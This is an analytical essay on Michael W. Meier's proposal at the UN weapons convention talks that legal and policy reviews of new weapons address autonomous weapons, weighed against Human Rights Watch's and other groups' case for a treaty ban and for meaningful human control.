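# Michael W. Meier and the campaign to ban autonomous weapons: can legal reviews of weapons do the work of a treaty?

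## What is a weapons review, and what did Meier propose?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2013. Michael W. Meier, an American military lawyer who led the US delegation there, proposed that states address the risks through thorough weapons reviews. In a weapons review, a state that plans to field a new weapon first checks whether international law forbids or restricts it. Human Rights Watch and its allies answer that even serious reviews cannot replace a treaty banning autonomous weapons.

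Meier has spent most of his career working for the US government. Articles of War, a law-of-war blog at the US military academy at West Point, outlines that career in its profile *Michael W. Meier*. He was an Army lawyer from 1986 to 2009 and retired as a colonel. He then worked in the State Department's legal office until 2016, where he headed the US delegation to the expert meetings on autonomous weapons. From 2016 to 2023 he was a civilian adviser to the Army on the law of war. In that job he reviewed every new weapon the Army proposed, as he had recommended other governments do, according to *The Policy and Law of Lethal Autonomy* (2021), an episode of the Army podcast The Convergence. Since then he has taught at Emory and Georgetown universities, and his consulting clients include OpenAI. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's profile *Mr Michael W. Meier* adds that he co-wrote a textbook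 on the law of armed conflict, published in July 2026. He presented his government's position in Geneva but wrote his articles and posts under his own name.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition, takes the other side. Human Rights Watch co-founded it, and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch was its coordinator in 2015 and 2016. In a *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Fifth Review Conference*, she said the coalition had more than 60 non-governmental organisations (Wareham, 2016). Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic works closely with Human Rights Watch on the subject. These ban advocates object to weapons that "select and engage targets without meaningful human control over individual attacks" (Human Rights Watch, 2016). They want the law to require meaningful human control, which means that a human must have real control over each use of force.

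The two sides met in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. UN papers there use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Ninety countries and about 50 campaigners took part in the second expert meeting, in April 2015 (Wareham, 2015, *Report on Activities*). The CCW decides by consensus, so one determined government can hold up a ban, and a modest, non-binding proposal has a better chance of being adopted.

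### How a review works

The treaty basis for weapons reviews is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977 to supplement the Geneva Conventions. It requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. "Means" covers weapons and equipment, and "method" covers how forces use them. The article lets each state choose its own review procedure.

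The United States never joined the protocol, but it has reviewed its weapons since 1974, three years before Article 36 existed. Meier explained the arrangement in a 2022 Articles of War post, *Responsible AI and Legal Review of Weapons*. Defense Department policy requires a legal review of any weapon the department intends to acquire, and each military service has its own regulation to carry this out. It is less clear whether the review is also a legal duty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said in a 2006 guide, which Meier cites, that the duty arguably falls on all states, including those that have not joined the protocol.

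Article 36 requires reviews of new methods of warfare, but US policy does not. Meier points out that software that finds targets or matches them to guns, but leaves the decision to a commander, is not a weapon, so it gets no weapons review in the United States.

Meier writes that the Army should review a weapon twice. The first review should come as early as possible, before full-scale development, while the design is still easy to change, and the second must come before the Army awards the first production contract. He notes that the regulation strictly requires only one review before fielding. Between the two reviews, a lawyer may talk informally with the developers as problems arise, though this does not happen with every weapon.

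In the states that conduct weapons reviews (about 20, according to the estimate Meier gives), specialists from several disciplines examine a technical description of the weapon and analyse tests of its performance. Lawyers need this material, as well as knowledge of the law, to judge whether the weapon meets the legal requirements.

Then come three questions:

1. Does a specific rule, in a treaty or in customary international law, prohibit or restrict the weapon? Blinding lasers fail here, because a CCW protocol bans them.
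2. If no such rule exists, is the weapon's intended use calculated to cause superfluous injury, meaning suffering that serves no military purpose?
3. Is the weapon inherently indiscriminate? A weapon is, if nobody can direct it at a military target. The bomb-carrying balloons that Japan released across the Pacific in the Second World War are a stock example.

A weapon that passes all three may still be approved with conditions. The lawyer also works out whether the law limits the use of this type of weapon, and whether soldiers will need special training or rules of engagement (rules on when they may fire) for it.

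The US delegation applied this test to autonomous weapons on 16 April 2015 in its statement *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015). On the first question, it found nothing in international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in war, that specifically prohibits or restricts autonomy in weapons. It said the answers to the other questions depend on the particular weapon, its use and the setting, and that the established approach "applies equally" to LAWS.

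Suppose an army wants to buy a flying munition that searches an area for tanks and dives on whatever it identifies as one. No treaty bans it, and its warhead wounds people in the same way as any other anti-tank warhead. The review therefore depends on the third question, whether the weapon is *inherently* indiscriminate, and so on how well the sensor and software tell a tank from a tractor. They may do so nearly always in an empty desert, but much less often in a town on market day. A munition that works in the desert is not inherently indiscriminate, so the reviewer would probably approve it and advise keeping it away from towns. Whether that is reassuring depends a good deal on whether commanders follow the advice, which no reviewer can guarantee.

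Ban advocates argued for a different answer to the first question by invoking the Martens Clause. Under this old provision of the law of war, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule applies. Goose and his colleagues saw strong evidence that fully autonomous weapons offend both. In the same statement of 16 April, the U.S. Delegation replied that the clause does not outlaw any particular weapon, least of all one that does not yet exist. It said the clause refers states back to the customary principles of IHL and may help to show where new norms are forming. The delegation accepted that a technology this complex could have unintended consequences, and therefore concluded that states needed "broader operational, safety, policy weapons reviews" that went beyond the legal review.

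### What Directive 3000.09 adds

The United States already had a model for the wider kind in Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. In the *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*, delivered on 13 April 2015, Meier (2015) listed what the directive adds to the ordinary purchasing process. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons, the weapons must meet technical criteria, and the directive assigns responsibility for overseeing their development. These measures are meant to make failures that could lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful, and to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This US standard varies with the weapon and the setting, and it does not require constant human control.

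These policy checks are separate from the legal review. Opinio Juris' *DOD Directive on "Autonomy in Weapons Systems"* (2012), a post on an international-law blog from when the directive appeared, explains that officials first examine a system during development to see whether it preserves the appropriate amount of human control, and a legal evaluation of the finished system follows. The post describes most of the directive as policy that tries to put law into effect early, with the legal review as the firm requirement.

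The US delegation explained that, under the policy in 2015, the armed forces could use human-supervised autonomous weapons only to defend manned bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and could not let the weapons select humans as targets, unless they had higher approval. The United States repeatedly said in Geneva that the directive neither encourages nor prohibits the development of LAWS.

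### The proposal in Geneva

The idea of turning this experience into guidance for other countries predates the 2015 meeting. In *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, delivered in November 2014, Meier (2014) told the CCW's members that the United States wanted more attention to how states evaluate new weapons. Such a discussion could produce a set of best practices, which might become a document all members could accept in time for the treaty's 2016 Review Conference. The United States offered to support extra meeting time for this discussion. Meier, by then in his tenth year at the CCW, ended by speaking warmly of the non-governmental organisations in the room, "even in those instances where our positions may differ".

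On 13 April 2015 the United States said it was "premature" to determine the outcome of the talks and asked states to concentrate on understanding the subject. It argued that a robust policy process can help to reduce the risks of developing new weapons, and offered its own as an example, which its delegates would spend the week explaining. Wareham noted that Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom also pointed to weapons reviews as a way to assess autonomous weapons.

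A year later, Meier made a specific request in the US opening statement of 11 April 2016, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (Meier, 2016). He asked the coming Review Conference to start work on a non-binding document. The document would describe a "comprehensive weapons review process" and collect policy, technical, legal and operational practices that states could draw on if they chose to develop LAWS or any other weapon that uses advanced technology.

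The word "comprehensive" matters here. In its separate U.S. Delegation Statement on "Weapons Review", the United States said that it meant more than a legal review. The opening statement gives one example of what the rest would include: the relationship between the human and the machine, which in the US view needs examination from the start of development, and which extends well beyond the moment when someone decides to fire. (For the same reason the United States preferred its own phrase about human judgment to "meaningful human control", which it found too subjective.)

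The United States argued that the document would make reviews more consistent and raise their quality in all states, and that it would let the CCW take a concrete step soon, while governments still disagreed about what LAWS were. It also stressed that the document would not endorse the weapons, since it would only help states considering them to review them properly. A guide to reviewing a weapon is not a recommendation to build it, but it rests on the assumption that building it may be lawful, and ban advocates wanted the CCW to rule that out.

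This request was also in some tension with the US refusal to discuss outcomes, which the same statement repeated, because a best-practices document is an outcome. The United States reconciled the two by calling the document an interim step that would leave the larger debate open. Even if one accepts this, the United States was treating other outcomes as premature but not the one it proposed.

There were practical reasons for such guidance apart from the American position. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argued in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, after the first two expert meetings, that reviews of increasingly autonomous weapons take a great deal of technical skill and money, which gives states a strong incentive to share information and find ways to cut the cost of testing. A small country with two military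 lawyers and no test range has more to gain from a good manual than the United States does. But the practices in the American document would have been ones that states "could consider using", and the statement mentions no outside check on whether they did.

Meier was making the case under his own name at the same time. His article "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS): Conducting a Comprehensive Weapons Review", whose title shares a phrase with the US request, appeared in the Temple International & Comparative Law Journal's *Volume 30, Number 1* (2016). The issue's contents went online the day before he spoke in Geneva. According to Temple Law, the journal had planned the series as short and often provocative think-pieces for a workshop. Two years later, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a chapter in the book *Complex Battlespaces*, Meier (2018) contrasted groups that seek a binding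 prohibition with those who expect technology to keep making weapons more discriminate. He wrote that it was not yet clear which would prove right. The chapter addresses the question through the meaning of autonomy, the Pentagon's plans, the applicable law and the weapons review process.

In his 2022 post, Meier is more explicit than in his 2016 proposal about what lawyers cannot do in a review. The Defense Department had asked whether legal reviews could help put its ethical principles for AI into practice. Meier thought they were the wrong tool because they happen at fixed points, often just before fielding; lawyers are not ethicists; and many AI systems are not weapons, so they never reach a weapons reviewer. He wanted a standing team of senior policy officials, engineers, lawyers and ethicists, with everyone in the acquisition process sharing responsibility. He trusts the three-question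 test to settle whether a weapon is lawful, but does not expect it to resolve every concern about AI in war. He also thinks the American process "has worked very well", though he gives no cases in the post to support this.

In its September 2020 statement to the *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the United States was still recommending good practices for legal reviews, such as having developers consult lawyers regularly and having states review a weapon again when they modify it.

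Ban advocates did not object to better reviews, but they disputed what reviews could replace. In a briefing for the April 2016 meeting, *Article 36 reviews and addressing Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Elizabeth Minor of the British campaign group Article 36 (named after the provision) called efforts to improve and spread reviews "welcome and necessary" (Minor, 2016). The ICRC, which is not part of the Campaign, told the 2015 meeting in closing that encouraging national reviews was no substitute for states considering international options on the legal and ethical limits of autonomy.

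On 13 April 2015, the first day of that meeting and the day of Meier's opening statement, Human Rights Watch had told delegates that greater transparency, serious weapons reviews and best practices were desirable "but clearly not nearly enough". It named no country, but its list matches what the United States had suggested five months earlier. Human Rights Watch feared that programmers, manufacturers and soldiers could all escape liability when an autonomous weapon killed unlawfully. It also expected police and border forces to use the weapons, in settings where human rights law applies. These concerns had little to do with the quality of weapons reviews.

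Steve Goose, who directed the organisation's work on arms, was a little more accommodating at the end of the week. In *Statement to Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Side Event*, Goose (2015) said that a mandate for future talks limited to transparency and legal reviews would not be enough, though both could be useful parts of a broader mandate. He wanted that broader mandate to put a preemptive prohibition first. He asked for three to four weeks of formal talks in 2016, followed by negotiations that would produce, within a year or two, a new CCW protocol banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons.

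## Are weapons reviews too rare and too secret to rely on?

A weapons review can stop a bad weapon only if the state that wants the weapon carries out the review. In April 2016 Minor told CCW delegates that, as far as anyone knew, only a small minority of states conducted reviews. The full briefing from the group Article 36 (2016) put the number below 30. In 2022 Meier estimated it at about 20, which makes the problem look slightly worse than his critics had suggested.

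Both sides agree that reviews are rare. In September 2016 Meier sat on a panel in Sanremo, Italy, with Richard Moyes, the managing partner of the group Article 36, and Blaise Cathcart, then the top lawyer of the Canadian armed forces. Cathcart defended reviews throughout, but he said "it is not a good story" about the small number of states with a declared process, according to the published proceedings, the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *Weapons and the International Rule of Law* (2017).

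### How many states review?

By 2022, 174 states had joined Additional Protocol I, which requires them to review new weapons. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, wrote that year in the foreword to Jevglevskaja's *International Law and Weapons Review* that roughly a tenth of them had known systems for doing so. Meier's figure of 20 states gives about the same fraction, but the comparison is rough because the United States reviews its weapons without being a party. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) reported that Israel, which is also not a party, set out its views on reviews at the April 2016 meeting.

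It is also unclear what counts as reviewing. Cathcart said Canada had reviewed weapons for years but had not formalised the process, although it had pledged to the ICRC that it would. The U.S. Department of Defense (2017) told researchers that it has no "single, formal" review mechanism. A strict count of formal mechanisms could leave out both countries. Boothby suspects that some other states review weapons occasionally without a system.

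Some published figures are lower. *Conducting Article 36 Legal Reviews for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Cochrane, 2020) lists only eight states, but the list comes from a 2006 source, and the paper wrongly includes the United States among the 174 parties. The two estimates from 2022 appear to be the most recent.

The share of states that conduct reviews may be a poor guide to the share of new autonomous weapons that get one. A few countries develop most advanced weapons, and some of them do conduct reviews. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among six states that outlined their procedures at the CCW in 2015. The share of new autonomous weapons that get a review could therefore be well above a tenth. But a seller's review doesn't establish that the buyer can lawfully use the weapon, because the buyer may have joined different treaties. Canada develops few weapons, and its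 lawyers mostly review what others have made. The group Article 36 pointed out that nobody knows whether every state that might build or buy autonomous weapons conducts reviews.

### Is a manual quicker than a rule?

The United States responded to the rarity of reviews with its proposed guide to good practice, which a state that had never reviewed a weapon could copy from. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) later described the procedures of nine states, partly as models for others. The talks on autonomous weapons had also helped, and in 2016 the ICRC noted "unprecedented levels of attention" to the duty to review.

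Attention has not yet produced many reviews, though. The CCW's members urged states to start reviewing weapons as early as 2006, and Cochrane's list of eight states with review systems comes from a source published that year. By 2022 the estimate was about 20. The two counts probably don't measure the same thing, but if they did, twelve more states would have set up systems in sixteen years. At that pace, most parties to the protocol would still have no system at the end of the century. Boothby suggests that the number is low because some states find reviews too difficult, while others ignore the duty or think it does not apply to them. A manual would help the first group more than the second.

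The group Article 36 objected that getting more states to review weapons would require "significant development of capacity around the world" and would divert effort from the main task. It thought agreeing on an international rule on autonomous weapons would be more direct and more effective.

Negotiating a rule has not turned out to be quicker. Human Rights Watch (2022) and the International Human Rights Clinic wrote, as the ninth year of CCW meetings on the subject ended, that the talks were "going nowhere". According to a United Nations transcript, the CCW's expert group still had formulating "a set of elements of an instrument" on its agenda in 2026. Human Rights Watch blames the forum and wants states to negotiate elsewhere. That may be right, but then a rule would be quicker only if states negotiated it outside the CCW, and the group Article 36 was addressing CCW delegates about the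 CCW when it claimed a rule would be quicker.

A second argument in the same briefing seems stronger. Reviewers look first at what states have explicitly banned, so a clear ban makes their work easier, especially in countries with few experts. A lawyer with no test range can recognise a blinding laser from its technical description. The wording of a ban on autonomous weapons would determine how much it helped reviewers. It is much harder to tell from a technical description whether a human keeps meaningful control of a weapon, and a small country might still need the engineers it lacks.

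### Who can check a review?

Article 36 provides for no inspectors or reporting system. A state need not publish a review's result or tell anyone that the review took place. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023) describes the process as internal and dependent on good faith, with nobody empowered to hold states to account. Mines Action Canada, a disarmament group, complained in Geneva that few states were willing even to discuss how they review weapons.

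The United States is more open than most about its review procedures. In its 2017 answers to the SIPRI questionnaire, which it intended to publish "in the interests of transparency", it pointed to the public directives and regulations that govern its reviews. Parties to the protocol may even have a duty to share their review procedures. Gilles Giacca, a legal adviser at the ICRC, argued in Sanremo that these procedures are covered by Article 84, which requires parties to send one another the laws and regulations they adopt to apply the protocol.

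The United States is not unusual in limiting access to the results of its reviews. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, Belgium shows its reviews only to officials who need to see them, though it does not classify them. The Netherlands has the same restriction, and Germany decides case by case.

Meier says reviews are kept confidential because they often contain manufacturers' proprietary information and technical specifications that need protection. Giacca gave similar reasons, and Moyes told the Sanremo panel, "I think we can understand why that's the case". But Moyes objected that states cannot use reviews to build a common international standard if they cannot read each other's reasoning, and that no one can test the evidence behind a decision. He recalled a government that told its parliament it had carefully weighed the military usefulness of cluster munitions against the risk to civilians.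 When the government was asked what data it had gathered on civilian harm where it had used them, it emerged that it had gathered none.

The panel's chair asked Meier how anyone can tell, with so much secrecy, whether governments use the best evidence. Meier replied, "I'm not so sure about the best evidence piece," and moved on to why armies conduct reviews. He said they owe it to commanders, to the soldiers who operate the weapons and to their own civilian population. These are good reasons to conduct reviews, but outsiders cannot use them to judge whether a given review was any good.

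The next question was whether a review had ever led anyone to change or abandon a weapon. Neither Meier nor Cathcart gave an example. Both said lawyers work with the developers early so that the problem never arises, and Meier added that it would be a disservice to declare a weapon unlawful after the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

Reviews may plausibly resolve problems before a formal refusal. Dutch reviewers warn the requesting office early if a refusal is coming, so that it can withdraw the request or submit something else. But outsiders cannot distinguish a process that quietly fixes every problem from one that approves everything. The group Article 36 had noted a lack of evidence that reviews ever prevented the adoption of a problematic weapon, but secrecy keeps such evidence scarce whether or not reviews work. States can partly address this by disclosing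 results without naming weapons. The Dutch did so when they reported that they had approved very few weapons without conditions and had extensively revised one opinion in 2015.

### The Precision Strike Missile

Meier himself gave the clearest illustration of the problem. His April 2026 article in Just Security, *"Precision Strike Missiles" (PrSMs) in Iran War*, concerns a new US Army missile with a range of at least 499 kilometres. People choose the coordinates the missile flies to, so it is not an autonomous weapon, but it comes under the same review system.

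US Central Command announced on 4 March 2026 that American forces had used the missile in combat for the first time, against Iran. On 29 March the New York Times reported that one may have struck a sports hall and the elementary school beside it in the southern city of Lamerd, near a military facility. Local officials quoted in Iranian media said this strike and others nearby had killed at least 21 people. Two days after the report, Central Command said the accusations were false and the weapon seen on video looked like an Iranian cruise missile. Meier observed that the command offered little evidence for this, and cited an article saying it was investigating the strike.

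Meier then put the missile through the three questions of a review, using public information:

- **Is it in a prohibited class?** No. It has a single warhead and releases no smaller bombs, so it is not a cluster munition.
- **Is its intended use calculated to cause superfluous injury?** Apparently not. The warhead bursts above the target and throws out tungsten pellets, and the United States already has weapons that do much the same. Meier would still want the reviewer to check data on the wounds. The military need is for range, because the missile's predecessor reached only 300 kilometres.
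- **Is it inherently indiscriminate?** Not as designed. Early reports suggest that at least half the missiles land within a metre of the point aimed at. How far the pellets spread is unclear, and if the radius is large, the reviewer might advise against using the missile in populated areas.

He concluded that the missile is lawful if the test data confirm the published figures. A lawful weapon can still be used unlawfully, and he thought it was too early to say what had caused the strike.

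The Army approved production of the missile in July 2025. Its regulation required a legal review before production, and Meier presumes that one took place, but he writes that this is "unknown" because reviews are not public. He adds that he knows from experience of new weapons that reached the forces without a legal review. In those cases, the practice was to conduct one as soon as the reviewer found out.

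A good deal of Meier's account supports the critics. Three years after leaving his post as the Army's reviewer, he could not tell whether the Army had reviewed its most prominent new missile. Even in a system as old as the American one, some weapons go unreviewed, and the remedy he describes depends on someone telling the reviewer. His reasons for confidentiality explain why the Army keeps a review's contents secret, but hardly why it could not say that a review exists and when a lawyer signed it.

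In the article's conclusion, Meier quotes with approval the reasons for reviews given by Hays Parks, the lawyer who set up the American system. One is that a review provides an immediate answer to questions about a weapon's legality when something goes wrong on the battlefield. But when people asked such questions after Lamerd, a former reviewer had to answer them from press reports.

Meier concedes that some reviews are missed, but he gives no number, and they may be few. He does not say that the Army skipped the review of this missile, and he found no sign that the missile is unlawful. If people chose the wrong target at Lamerd, even a perfect review of the missile would not have prevented the deaths. He was also not answering the Campaign, which his article does not mention. He still thinks well of the review process, but he has shown that the public must take it on trust.

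### Which reforms could a voluntary guide include?

The International Human Rights Clinic and the group Article 36 looked for remedies in British and European Union rules on nuclear power, medicines, pesticides and less-lethal police weapons, where regulators also deal with uncertain risks to people. The table compares their main recommendations, as of April 2016, with existing practice and with the non-binding guide that the United States was proposing that month.

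| Reform | Existing practice | Could the guide include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers from several disciplines | Belgium's commission includes a military doctor; Germany calls on all the relevant branches of its defence ministry | Yes |
| Several phases of review | The US Army generally reviews twice; Germany may review in steps as development proceeds | Yes |
| Repeat review on new evidence of harm | Belgium's rules call for a fresh review when new information appears; the United States reviews again when a modification changes a weapon's function | Yes, though it would go beyond the American trigger |
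| Published procedures | Nine states, including the United States, described theirs to SIPRI | Yes |
| Published results | The United States does not publish them; Belgium and the Netherlands restrict access | Perhaps as summaries |
| Clear political accountability | The Dutch defence minister takes the final decision | Yes |
| Independent enforcement | Article 36 provides for none | Only as a recommendation |

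Much of the list was therefore compatible with what the United States wanted, and some of it was already American practice. The disagreement is over the reforms that would let somebody other than the armed forces start, read or enforce a review.

In Sanremo, Moyes said that reviewers judge a weapon by its hypothetical use, before anyone has fired it in war, while patterns of harm emerge only over time. Meier replied that he had to "disagree a little bit", because American lawyers review an existing weapon again whenever a modification changes its function. This safeguard matters for autonomous weapons, whose software may change often, but it only partly answers Moyes's objection. Suppose the tank-hunting munition from the earlier example passes its review and then destroys a dozen tractors in its first month of service. Nobody has modified it, so the rule Meier described would not require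 another review, though the Belgian rule would.

By 2026 Meier had moved closer to Moyes's position. He wrote in Just Security that if a design flaw or defect in the missile caused the Lamerd strike, the Army should withdraw the weapon until engineers had fixed and retested it. Evidence of harm would then be enough to justify withdrawal. But the armed forces would first have to find the flaw and admit it, and Central Command denied that the strike was American.

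Drug regulators see manufacturers' trade secrets and still publish their decisions, with the secrets removed, so proprietary information does not justify withholding everything about a weapons review. Military secrets are a harder problem. If an army announced that it would not fire a certain missile within 200 metres of houses, its enemy could protect its vehicles from that missile by parking them near houses. A government could avoid this by publishing only a list of the weapons it has reviewed, or yearly totals of approvals, conditions and refusals.

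Independent enforcement fits less well with a voluntary document than the other reforms do. The Australian Human Rights Commission has suggested something milder, a UN special rapporteur on new military technologies, who could investigate and report but not compel. A national body might achieve more. For example, a parliamentary committee with security clearance could check that every weapon in service has a review on file, without publishing the reviews. Such checks would catch the lapses that Meier described. The American guide could have recommended a body of this kind, though the governments that most need one are probably the least likely to set it up.

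## Can a weapons review secure meaningful human control?

If every state reviewed its weapons and let outsiders read the results, ban advocates would still object. They most want to protect meaningful human control, and no rule tells reviewers to check for it. Their argument has two premises:

1. In a weapons review, a state checks whether existing international law forbids or restricts a weapon.
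2. Existing law contains no express rule that a human must have meaningful control over each use of force.

It follows that a weapon without such control can pass a review.

The group Article 36 put the second premise to CCW delegates in April 2016, arguing that states had not agreed what type or level of human control makes a weapon lawful, so reviewers in different countries had no shared basis for judging it. The United States accepts both premises. The U.S. Delegation found no rule in IHL against autonomy, and argued in April 2015 that a type of weapon needs no rule authorising it as long as no rule prohibits it. The two sides therefore agree about what a review does but not about whether that is a defect.

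In *Making the Case* (2016), Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic quoted the American proposal for a best-practices document on weapons reviews. They replied that a voluntary document would carry less authority than a treaty, and that discussing reviews distracted the CCW from the weapons themselves. They also thought reviews were too narrow. Military reviewers check whether a weapon complies with the law in armed conflict, so they would ignore the ethics of letting a machine use force and the possibility of police using the weapon.

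The complaint about ethics is accurate. Article 36 requires a legal assessment but not an ethical one, as Russell Buchan, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, confirms in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026). The complaint about human rights is only partly right. Article 36 covers any rule of international law that binds the state, and Buchan reads that as including human rights law, though practice varies. A robot built purely for the police would be exempt, because in his view the duty to review starts only when the state sees a military use for it.

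*Making the Case* also contains an argument that is in tension with its argument about human control. Human Rights Watch expects autonomous weapons to break existing law anyway, because telling a fighter from a civilian can mean reading tone of voice or body language, and weighing civilian harm against military advantage takes human judgment. If that is right, a competent reviewer should reject these weapons without any new rule. Human Rights Watch answers that states would reach different conclusions about whether the weapons are lawful, and that a ban would remove the doubt. But the argument about human control then matters most for a weapon that does comply with existing law.

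The group Article 36 thought the real issue was a broader shift in human control over force, caused by a whole set of technologies, but reviewers look at one purchase at a time. Each approval can become a precedent for the next, until an army has given up a degree of control that nobody would have approved in a single step. A year earlier, the U.S. Delegation had taken the opposite view, that people can discuss these questions accurately only for a particular weapon, use and context. Reviewers need that kind of detail, but judging each weapon separately leaves nobody responsible for the combined effect of the decisions.

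### Does the Martens Clause fill the gap?

Ban advocates do have one way to argue that existing law is not silent: the Martens Clause, with its principles of humanity and dictates of public conscience. In *Heed the Call* (2018), Human Rights Watch and the Clinic described three readings of it:

- It only reminds states that customary law still applies when treaties are silent.
- Humanity and public conscience are legal standards of their own, and a weapon that offends either is unlawful.
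- They guide the interpretation of other rules in cases of doubt.

Human Rights Watch finds the first reading unsatisfactory because it makes the words about humanity and conscience redundant. The second reading would weaken the argument against reviews, because a reviewer could then reject a weapon under existing law. The ICRC's 2006 guide for reviewers supports the second reading, but by 2018 the ICRC acknowledged a debate over whether the clause is a binding standard or an ethical guideline. Buchan agrees that the second reading would powerfully constrain weapons that target people autonomously, but he rejects it because he finds that states do not follow it in practice, and he prefers the third. His evidence includes the American statement of April 2015.

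The International Court of Justice observed that the Martens Clause had been effective in addressing rapid changes in military technology. Human Rights Watch quotes this, and so does the United States in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the CCW. But they draw different lessons from it. The United States explained that its reviewers already consider humanity when they ask whether a weapon causes superfluous injury. Human Rights Watch takes humanity to mean compassion and respect for human dignity, which it believes no machine can have, and data on wounds cannot settle whether it is right.

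A reviewer who accepted the second reading would still have to find out what the public conscience dictates. Human Rights Watch cites a 2015 survey in which 56 per cent of 1,002 people from 54 countries opposed developing and using the weapons. That is fewer than 19 people per country on average, and a military lawyer would be very unlikely to reject a weapon because of it. Blinding lasers are a better precedent. Experts invoked the clause against them in the early 1990s, and states banned them in 1995 without agreeing that existing law already did. But states negotiated that ban, so it supports the case for a treaty more than the idea that reviewers could apply the clause themselves.

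### Is "appropriate levels of human judgment" any clearer?

Speaking for the United States in April 2016, Meier argued that "meaningful human control" is too subjective and draws attention to the moment of firing, even though people also shape what a weapon does by designing and deploying it. The United States therefore preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a disarmament group's newsletter on the talks, complained that the United States had not made clear how much judgment an individual attack required. The 2018 paper, published after Meier had left the State Department, gave the fullest explanation.

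The paper makes a good case for the word "judgment". The United States argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever the weapon recommends has full control of the weapon but exercises little judgment. Less control can also serve human intentions better, as with a US Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

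Ban advocates could accept most of this. In a statement to the CCW that April, Human Rights Watch (2018) said that some states add a word such as "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate" to "control" so that the control will not be illusory. The button-presser's control is illusory in this sense.

"Appropriate" is the weaker part of the phrase. The United States calls it a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a weapon. Less human involvement is sometimes more appropriate, as when a ship's defences must shoot down an incoming missile. This flexibility is reasonable, but it sets no minimum level of human involvement, so a reviewer could not use the term to fail a weapon.

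Ban advocates have not fully defined their term either, as the group Article 36 admitted in 2016. It pointed to four proposed elements: predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgment with a chance to intervene, and accountability. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also specified that humans must control the selection of targets and every individual attack. Their phrase is therefore somewhat more definite than the American one, though much depends on what counts as one attack. If a commander sends a weapon to search a valley for an hour and it destroys three tanks, that could count as one attack or three.

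The American wording has not become easier to apply since then. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". A lawyer who examines a weapon years before anyone fires it cannot test for good faith, because it is a quality of the commander.

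The policy review under Directive 3000.09 requires senior Pentagon officials to check whether a weapon allows appropriate human judgment. The legal review alone would not require this check. The 2016 US proposal might have spread such policy checks to other countries, since its guide was meant to cover more than law. But in 2018 the United States wrote that codifying best practices on human-machine interaction was impractical because technology would soon make them obsolete. It recommended that states exchange their practices instead.

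### A loitering munition under review

The tank-hunting munition in the earlier examples is a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Suppose it can fly for two hours, its onboard software picks the target, and nobody confirms the choice.

The munition still passes on all three questions, and the reviewer never had to ask whether a human approves each strike. A treaty requiring meaningful human control could change the answer to the first question. The second, on superfluous injury, does not depend on who or what chose the target, and good results from desert tests would probably be enough to satisfy the third.

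The reviewer can advise soldiers not to use the weapon in towns, and engineers can program it to stay within a boundary. The United States argued in 2018 that an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex is comparable to artillery fired at the same area. The comparison is persuasive when everything inside the boundary is a lawful target, but an area searched for tanks usually contains other things. Human Rights Watch also doubts that such limits last. Defenders of cluster munitions used to describe lawful strikes in unpopulated desert, but armies then used the weapons in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

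The delay between launch and strike is harder to deal with. At launch the commander may know of a tank on an empty road, but ninety minutes later a bus full of evacuees may have stopped beside it. The law forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Human Rights Watch insists that whether the harm is excessive depends on conditions when the weapon strikes, which a commander can only guess at beforehand.

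American policy addresses part of the problem. Under Directive 3000.09, even an attack on an authorised target can count as unintended if circumstances change significantly in the meantime, for example because of a ceasefire. The weapon must finish within the time its commander intended, break off, or request further human input. A reviewer could set a limit of ten minutes instead of two hours, which would make the bus less likely to arrive unnoticed, but the three questions include no standard for choosing that limit.

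The test results may also mislead. At a 2018 event covered in Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018), Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency said that an autonomous system works only within its "design space", the conditions its makers had in mind. He added that it soon becomes unpredictable outside those conditions, and that perfect predictability is impossible. Buchan adds that developers often cannot explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so it may have done well in tests partly by luck. An enemy can also try to deceive the software, for instance by altering a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military vehicle.

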